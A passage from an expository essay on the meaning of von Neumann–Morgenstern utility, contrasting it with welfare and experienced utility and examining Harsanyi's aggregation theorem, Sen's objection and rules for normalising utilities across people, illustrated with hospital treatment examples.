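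In this case, attitudes to risk need a separate account. Quiggin traces this requirement to Allais, who argued in 1953 that a theory of risky choice needs both a cardinal utility for sure outcomes and a separate attitude to uncertainty. In the 1970s and 1980s, several researchers tried to provide this with two utility functions, one for strength of preference and a curved version of it for gambles, as in account 2 of the man who pays $9. Wakker gives three reasons why this approach lost support. First, fluctuating preferences, errors and distorted probabilities seemed able to explain the differences between the two functions. Second, the approach still used expected utility for gambles, so it could not explain Allais's choices. Third, it was doubtful that anyone could observe the function for strength of preference.

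Wakker prefers rank-dependent utility, which represents a person's special attitude to risk with probability weights and keeps one utility function for everything else. Suppose every dollar matters equally to the man in Luce and Raiffa's example, and he gives a weight of only 0.1 to the 50% chance of paying nothing. The gamble is then worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9 dollars to him, which explains why he is indifferent between the gamble and paying $9 for certain. Unlike account 1, this account predicts that someone with such weights will violate independence in other choices.

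That is an advance, because an experiment can now check part of the argument about meaning. But if the man satisfies independence, his weights equal the probabilities, and Wakker's approach implies that the tenth dollar matters to him as much as the first nine. The approach assumes that the utility curve never reflects caution, and choices between gambles can't support that assumption. Wakker presents the single notion of utility as a goal for science rather than something the axioms imply, and acknowledges weaknesses in the theory meant to achieve it. For example, a slight change in one prize can suddenly alter the weights if it changes the order of the prizes.

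John Broome defends a single notion for a different reason. In *Weighing Goods*, he discusses what he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one option is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives her at least as great an expectation of good. The hypothesis is about what is better for her, which may not be what she prefers. Broome suggests that we have no exact idea of *how much* better one thing is than another until we have to weigh differences against each other, and that weighing them under uncertainty can give the idea its meaning. On this view, if an 85% chance of curing the pain exactly balances a 15% risk of death, that balance is what it means for the loss to be between five and six times as large as the gain.

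This would make the misreading true by definition, at least for someone whose preferences match what is good for her. The definition is attractive because people who insist that utility differences are not real differences in value often can't say what the real ones are. But we also weigh differences when there is no risk, such as when we decide whether a better year now is worth a worse one later. If those judgements give different ratios, it isn't clear why we should prefer the ratios we get from gambles. Most of us are also confident that $9 matters more than $1 without considering a gamble.

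### Giving away a cure

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for her, and it differs from VNM utility. Suppose the patient's sister has the same pain, and the patient owns the only dose of a safe new cure and gives it to her sister. An outcome includes everything the patient cares about, so the two outcomes are "I am cured and my sister is in pain" and "my sister is cured and I am in pain". She prefers the second, so every VNM utility function for her must assign it the higher number.

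People might say that she sacrificed her own utility for her sister's. Critch points out in *VNM expected utility theory* that this is a contradiction if they mean VNM utility. To sacrifice it, she would have to choose an option with lower expected utility than another available to her, which means an option she likes less. This is impossible if her preferences are only a record of her choices. If they are judgements that may differ from her choices, she could do it through a slip or a moment of weakness, but she made this gift because she wanted her sister to be well.

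She has sacrificed her welfare, because she could have been free of pain and now isn't. This isn't paradoxical, since people care about many things besides how their own lives go.

Anyone who satisfies the axioms and acts on their preferences maximises their own utility, but this doesn't make them selfish, because "their own utility" covers whatever they care about, including other people. Someone who confuses this utility with well-being may wrongly conclude that everybody is selfish. A hospital that used VNM utilities to measure how its patients were doing would make a related mistake. It would record a patient who chose to give away her cure as better off for having done so, even though she was lying awake in pain.

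Critch expects a person's VNM utility and welfare to be highly correlated, but does not think one accurately approximates the other. The correlation is probably strongest for choices that affect nobody else and that the person understands well. The patient's choice about her own operation may be a good example, if she has no family to worry about and knows what life after surgery is like.

### Pleasure and pain

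Critch takes the distinction from *Back to Bentham?*, a 1997 article by Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin. For the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, utility meant pleasure and pain, which Kahneman and his co-authors call experienced utility. They distinguish it from decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. VNM utility is a kind of decision utility.

A 1993 experiment by Kahneman and three colleagues shows that decision utility and experienced utility can diverge widely. Participants held one hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for a further half-minute while the water became slightly warmer but stayed unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, most chose the longer one, which therefore had the higher decision utility. Its experienced utility was lower, since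 it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and some more, but it ended less badly and they seem to have remembered it as better.

To measure the patient's experienced utility, a researcher could ask her to rate her pain every hour. These ratings would show how she feels, which her answer of 85% does not. But they could not replace that answer, because she cannot rate death and her choice may depend on things that pain ratings don't measure, such as wanting to finish a book or see her grandchildren grow up. People who think only pleasure and pain matter to welfare will trust the ratings more than her choices, but those who think a good life also requires other things will want information that neither provides.

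### Real quantities or convenient descriptions

Utility may not be anything in the patient if it is neither pleasure, welfare nor strength of preference. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue against the idea that theorems of this kind show what a person's utilities are. Their main target is theorems like Savage's, which produce probabilities as well as utilities, but the argument also applies to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Meacham and Weisberg point out that representing a bank machine as a human teller who never tires of work doesn't make the machine a human teller.

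Their other example is about Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still acts to keep her safe. His utilities under the theorem are the same as before, so they no longer describe what he wants. Meacham and Weisberg argue that anyone who objects that no mind could work like this is making an extra assumption about psychology, which needs its own evidence.

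The most direct defence is that people satisfy the axioms and that the numbers describe their actual desires. Meacham and Weisberg reply by citing the experiments on Allais's choices, as well as everyday behaviour. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. A defender can say that they get more satisfaction from the first bargain. But if utility has to include every impulse and habit that affects a choice, it no longer distinguishes what people want from what gets in their way.

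A weaker defence is that the numbers are approximately right, as in many scientific models. Meacham and Weisberg object that prospect theory and its relatives are just as general and approximate people better. We already knew the things expected utility does get right, such as that people risk more on things they are more confident about.

These replies have less force in the case of this section's patient, who is assumed to satisfy the axioms. The relevant defence for her is that *if* a person satisfies the axioms, the function describes her real utilities. Meacham and Weisberg call this an incredible claim to make without evidence, because a person could come to satisfy the axioms in many ways. The ambiguity about strength of preference supports their objection. A patient who feels that the pain puts her halfway between death and full health, and who is cautious in just the right way, satisfies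 every axiom and has a VNM utility of 0.85 for living with the pain, even though nothing she feels about it corresponds to that number.

One can also avoid the problem by defining "utility" as whatever function the theorem provides. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this definition makes the theory's advice empty. If having utilities means having preferences that fit expected utility, then anyone who has utilities already maximises their expected value, and telling her to do so adds nothing. They also consider treating the definition as a more exact replacement for the everyday idea of desire. They judge it by the standards of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted such a replacement to be simple, precise, fruitful and similar to the original. In their view the definition is simple and precise but does poorly on fruitfulness and similarity, since most people violate the axioms and so would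 have no utilities.

Luce and Raiffa's position is more modest, and most of the criticism above doesn't apply to it. They saw no need to assume that a person has an underlying utility function, and wanted only a convenient way to represent preferences and work out what follows from them. Meacham and Weisberg warn that people who deny that utilities are real still need evidence for their claims about them. But the patient's choices are the only evidence needed for the claim that 0.85 summarises them. A number that only summarises her choices can't also explain them, and treating it as an explanation is the first fallacy on Luce and Raiffa's list.

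A modeller who wants the number to explain something has to look for evidence of it outside gambles, as Wakker's comparison with mass suggests. One option is the time trade-off, which asks how many healthy years the patient considers as good as ten years with the pain. Suppose other questions have shown that each year matters equally to her. If she answers eight and a half, two quite different methods agree, which is some evidence that 0.85 measures how she regards the pain. If she answers five, the 0.85 is probably due in large part to her fear of the operation.

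## Comparing and adding the utilities of different people

Von Neumann and Morgenstern pointed out that their theory gave no basis for comparing the utilities of different people. A hospital that wants to do the most good for its patients as a group needs such a comparison, and adding up the patients' utilities looks like an easy way to make one.

Suppose the hospital can afford to treat only one of two patients. One is the woman with chronic pain, which has a utility of 0.85 for her. The other is a man who will go blind without treatment. He is indifferent between blindness and an operation with a 75% chance of full health and a 25% chance of death, so blindness has a utility of 0.75 for him. Each cares only about their own health.

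| Hospital's choice | Her utility | His utility | Sum | Sum after doubling hers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat her pain | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Save his sight | 0.85 | 1 | 1.85 | 2.70 |

The first sum favours saving his sight. But doubling her utilities changes none of her preferences, and the sum then favours treating her pain.

Adding a constant to her utilities would not have changed the comparison, because it would have raised both sums equally. But to add her utilities to his, the hospital has to know how many units on his scale equal one unit on hers, and it can't learn that from the patients' choices between gambles.

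### Harsanyi's theorem

For about ten years after 1944, most commentators thought VNM utility had little or no relevance to questions about the good of society, according to Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*. The economist John Harsanyi set out to prove them wrong and to defend utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. In 1955 he published a theorem that seemed to support this view.

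The theorem is about a group of people and a "society" that also ranks lotteries. Society's ranking may simply be the moral view of one person, such as the hospital's director. Harsanyi assumed three things:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. Society's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
3. Whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is also indifferent.

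Let *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ be VNM utility functions for the *n* people and *W* one for society. Then there are numbers *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and *b* such that, for every outcome *x*,

*W*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *b*.

Society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. The third assumption, called Pareto indifference, allows negative weights, so a society could satisfy it while always wanting the opposite of what one member wants. To rule this out, one can add that society prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody finds it better and nobody finds it worse. One can then always choose weights that are all positive.

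Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the sum with little mathematics. For the two patients, let *W*(pain, blind) be society's utility when she lives in pain and he lives blind, and so on, with *W*(death, death) = 0.

First, compare two tosses of a fair coin. In one, heads means that she lives in pain and he lives blind, and tails means that both die. In the other, heads means that she lives in pain and he dies, and tails means that she dies and he lives blind. Both tosses give her an even chance of pain or death, and both give him an even chance of blindness or death. Each patient is indifferent between the tosses, so society must be too. Their expected utilities are therefore equal, and doubling both gives

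*W*(pain, blind) = *W*(pain, death) + *W*(death, blind).

Next, suppose that he dies whatever happens. She finds the pain exactly as good as an 85% chance of full health, and he has nothing at stake, so society must find the two equally good as well. This means that *W*(pain, death) = 0.85*a*₁, where *a*₁ is *W*(health, death). In the same way, *W*(death, blind) = 0.75*a*₂, where *a*₂ is *W*(death, health). Putting these together,

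*W*(pain, blind) = 0.85*a*₁ + 0.75*a*₂.

The same argument works for any other pair of outcomes. It depends mostly on the coin toss, because society is allowed to consider only each person's own chances, not whether the two patients do well together or one does well while the other does badly.

This derivation assumes that any outcome for her can occur with any outcome for him. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's proof needed the same assumption, which he did not state until 1992. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes the original proof as mistaken and adds another to the many later proofs. Some of the later proofs do not need the assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that society's utility is still close to a weighted sum if its preferences violate the Pareto condition only slightly.

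### What the weights leave open

Harsanyi's theorem does not solve the hospital's problem. We can double the woman's utilities and halve her weight without changing society's ranking, but the theorem does not determine what the weights should have been to begin with. With both patients on a scale from 0 to 1, treating her pain adds 0.15*a*₁ and saving his sight adds 0.25*a*₂. A society that gives her more than five-thirds of his weight will treat her pain, one that gives her less will save his sight, and both satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

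Economists who evaluate policies often average people's VNM utilities with equal weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that this is consistent with the theorem but does not follow from it. Harsanyi held that anyone who ranks policies in line with his assumptions acts *as if* they had compared people's utilities, much as someone who satisfies Savage's postulates acts as if they had assigned probabilities. This is true, but it does not help a director who has not yet ranked the policies and wants to know how to do so.

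The assumptions can be challenged. Someone who thinks society should sometimes toss a coin to be fair, like the parent with one car, will not accept independence for society. The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes. Suppose both patients want the hospital to buy a scanner. She is sure the staff will use it for spines, and he is sure they will use it for eyes. They agree only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds, so it is not obvious that society should adopt their shared preference.

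### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi had published a different argument in 1953, in which an observer ranks policies while imagining an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's tastes and circumstances. Harsanyi thought this captured what it means to be impartial. The philosopher John Rawls later made the idea famous as the "veil of ignorance".

For the two patients, the observer has a ½ chance of being the woman and a ½ chance of being the man. Harsanyi assumed that the observer satisfies the axioms, and that if she were certain to be the woman, she would rank lotteries as the woman does. The observer's utilities for the woman's possible lives must then be a positive affine transformation of the woman's own, and the same goes for the man. The observer's expected utility for a policy is the average of the utilities she assigns to the woman's life and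 the man's life under that policy.

The observer still has to put the woman's life and the man's life on one scale, even though the probabilities here are equal and so nobody seems to get extra weight. Suppose the observer gives both deaths a utility of 0 and the woman's healthy life a utility of 1.

| Observer's utility for the man's healthy life | Treat her pain | Save his sight |
|---|---|---|
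| 0.8 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.80 | ½ × 0.85 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.825 |
| 0.5 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.375 = 0.6875 | ½ × 0.85 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.675 |

An observer who thinks less of the man's life, perhaps because he spends it watching television, would therefore let him go blind, although both observers respect both patients' preferences.

Harsanyi replied that all observers would make the same comparisons if they took full account of what causes people to have different tastes. Broome considers this a mistake, because the cause of a preference need not be one of the things the preference is about. In a chapter for the collection by Fleurbaey and colleagues, he uses himself as an example. He would rather be a philosopher with a philosopher's values than an economist with an economist's values, and he imagines that many economists would choose the opposite, even though both he and they know that he would enjoy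 economics if he were an economist. The same chapter discusses a theory by the economist Ken Binmore, who argues that social evolution will eventually bring everyone's comparisons into line. In Binmore's model, however, people come to attribute more intense preferences to those with more bargaining power, which an impartial observer should not do.

Rawls objected to the gamble itself. He thought people behind the veil should make the worst position in society as good as possible, measured by things like rights and income, rather than bet their futures on an average. He also complained that utilitarianism treats a loss to one person and a gain to another as if they happened in a single life. In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome explains the complaint this way: I may accept a bad year for the sake of two good ones, but your good years do not compensate me for my bad one.

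### A sum of what?

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's theorem as mathematics but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism, because utilitarians add up welfare and the sum in the theorem is of VNM utilities. In 1977 he wrote that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*.

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients with the same illness and preferences. Each patient has a VNM utility of 1 with the whole dose, 0.6 with half and 0.1 with none. Suppose also that a patient's welfare is the square of this utility, so half a dose gives a welfare of 0.36.

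| Use of the drug | VNM utilities | Sum of utilities | Welfare | Sum of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0.72 |
| All to one patient | 1 and 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 and 0.01 | 1.01 |

A society that adds up VNM utilities with equal weights splits the dose, whereas a utilitarian gives it all to one patient. In effect, the first society adds up the square roots of the patients' welfare, so an improvement counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, a rival to utilitarianism.

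The economist John Weymark sharpened the objection in 1991. Averaging utilities over the possible outcomes is only one way to represent a person's preferences between lotteries. Harsanyi's formula for society's utility is a simple sum when everyone's preferences are represented this way, but that means little, because the sum is partly a product of the notation. If we squared each patient's utility, society's formula would add the square roots of the new numbers, and every ranking would stay the same.

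The patients are cautious about welfare. Each would rather have a certain welfare of 0.36 than an even chance of 1 or 0.01, because the utility of 0.36 is 0.6, which is more than the average of 1 and 0.1. Society prefers to split the dose because of the same utility curve. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that, under Harsanyi's assumptions, a society's attitude to inequality has to match its members' attitude to risk. If people were neutral about risks to their welfare, society would be utilitarian.

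### Replies to Sen

Harsanyi replied that if we are going to judge policies by a weighted sum of VNM utilities anyway, refusing to call them welfare is a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". He was right that the name makes no difference to someone who already accepts his assumptions, since that person will split the drug whatever the numbers are called. But he offered the theorem as a reason to be a utilitarian, and someone deciding whether to add up welfare needs to know whether these numbers are welfare.

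Broome calls Sen's argument the "standard objection" but is not convinced by it. He replies that amounts of good get their exact meaning from weighing risks. If he is right, we were not justified in assigning a welfare of 0.36. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think this settled the ethical question.

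In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi along similar lines. She imagines workers moving cubic boxes who ask whether a box that is "twice as big" needs a door twice as wide. The question has no answer until somebody decides whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Greaves suggests that the meaning of "well-being" was just as unsettled before the 1940s. On this view, Harsanyi picked one of several permissible meanings and proved something about it, which was neither a mistake nor a change of subject. Greaves accepts that this defence supports only a weighted sum, and she leaves aside comparisons between people.

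Greaves's case is strongest against critics who can't say what else welfare would be, but some people can. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends comparisons between people using Francis Edgeworth's old idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If we count each such increase as one unit, we get a scale that applies to everybody and doesn't depend on gambles. An awkward consequence is that a person who notices finer differences gains more units from the same improvement in her life.

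Fleurbaey and Mongin's reply is the most informative, because it does not define welfare as VNM utility. They start with a utilitarian who adds up welfare, measured without using VNM utility, and ranks only outcomes that involve no risk. They then ask whether that ranking can be extended to lotteries so that it satisfies the axioms and Pareto indifference. Under some technical conditions, this is possible only if each person's welfare is a positive affine transformation of their VNM utility.

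The drug example shows why. The utilitarian would rather give the whole dose to either patient than split it, so by independence he must also prefer tossing a coin for the whole dose to splitting it. But the toss gives each patient an expected utility of only 0.55, and both would rather have half a dose, which is worth 0.6 to them. He must either ignore what both patients want or give up independence. If half a dose were worth exactly 0.55 to them, both would be indifferent and he would still prefer the toss, which violates Pareto indifference. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) likewise concludes that one of Harsanyi's assumptions is much stronger than it looks, because it forces two different notions of utility to coincide.

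The utilitarian can still defend tossing the coin by saying that the patients are too timid and that the toss produces more welfare on average. But the argument shows that if welfare differs from VNM utility, he may have to override people's own preferences about risk, a consequence that Sen's objection had left vague. Fleurbaey and Mongin admit that one can avoid their conclusion by rejecting the axioms for society or the Pareto condition for gambles, and that there are serious arguments for rejecting either. They also don't show that the weights must be equal.

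Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Together with Harsanyi's assumptions, this makes everyone's utility the same function of welfare, apart from a constant. But the principle requires us to already know when two people are equally well off. It also implies that everybody has the same attitude to risks to their welfare, which is hard to believe of real people.

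### Putting everyone on the same scale

People who add utilities usually adopt a rule for fixing the scales. One rule, which Critch mentions in *VNM expected utility theory*, gives an extra dollar a utility of 1 for everyone, so a dollar would count as the same gain for a beggar and a billionaire. Another sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. Economists call the result relative utilitarianism. A third, which Critch prefers, gives everyone's utilities the same average and variance across the options.

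These rules can disagree. Suppose a donor offers to pay for one of four projects at the hospital. The woman wants the pain clinic and has a slight interest in the eye clinic. The man, whose hearing is failing as well, would be equally happy with an eye clinic or a hearing clinic. Neither cares about a new entrance. The last column divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which is 0.42 for her and 0.5 for him. (Equalising the averages as well would add the same constant to all four sums.)

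| Project | Her utility | His utility | Sum with equal ranges | Sum with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain clinic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.38 |
| Eye clinic | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| Hearing clinic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| New entrance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scaling the two people's utilities to have equal ranges favours the eye clinic, while scaling them to have equal variances favours the pain clinic. The woman cares almost entirely about one project, so her utilities vary less than the man's, and equalising the variances scales hers up more.

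Both rules also depend on which options are on the list. If the donor drops the new entrance, which nobody wanted, the variance rule switches to the eye clinic, by 2.34 to 2.22. The range rule's choice stays the same in that case, but adding an option can change it. Suppose someone adds the option of closing the existing eye ward, which has a utility of −1 for the man and 0 for the woman. His utilities now run from −1 to 1, and the rule rescales that range to one unit, so the difference between the pain clinic and the eye clinic shrinks to half a unit for him. The pain clinic then wins by 1.5 to 1.1, although nobody would consider closing the ward. An administrator who controls the list could therefore often control the result.

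Health economists avoid this by fixing the endpoints of the QALY scale at death and full health for every patient, whatever treatments are available. One can defend this as a way of counting everyone's life equally, but it is a moral decision. No patient's answer to a standard gamble could show that a healthy year is worth as much to one person as to another.

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* suggests combining people's choices instead of their utilities. If the woman would always choose the pain clinic, and the man would choose each of his two favourites half the time, a planner who gives them equal weight chooses the pain clinic with probability ½ and each of the other two clinics with probability ¼. This method needs no common scale, but it ignores how much each of them cares.

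### Equal power

Critch argues that rules of this kind share out power over a decision rather than welfare. If a group makes many decisions by adding up the utilities its members report, and has no such rule, a member could win every time by reporting enormous numbers. If everyone's reports must have the same average and variance, a member who puts a lot of weight on one option has less to put on the others, and nobody can dominate for long.

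The group might be deciding how much holiday each member gets or which charity to support. The choice of charity may make no difference to any member's own life, but the rule works just as well, because it gives each member a fair share of influence over where the money goes.

For the same reason, scaling everyone's utilities to the same range is a poor guide to who needs help. Suppose the woman is in agony and the man only slightly prefers one clinic to another. If we set both their ranges to 1, his mild preference between his best and worst options counts as much as her wish to be free of pain. That may be reasonable in a vote, where everyone counts equally however strongly they feel, but a hospital would be badly mistaken to treat the total as a measure of how much good it had done.

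Even as a way to share power, the rule is fair only over many decisions. Critch discusses an example by Stuart Armstrong, set in a world of six billion people. One project gives everyone one unit of normalised utility, while another gives slightly over twelve billion units to one random person and takes one unit from everyone else. The second project has the larger total. If there were trillions of such projects, everyone would get a turn. With only one, a single person gets nearly everything, and Critch would allow someone to give that outcome a low utility because it is unfair.
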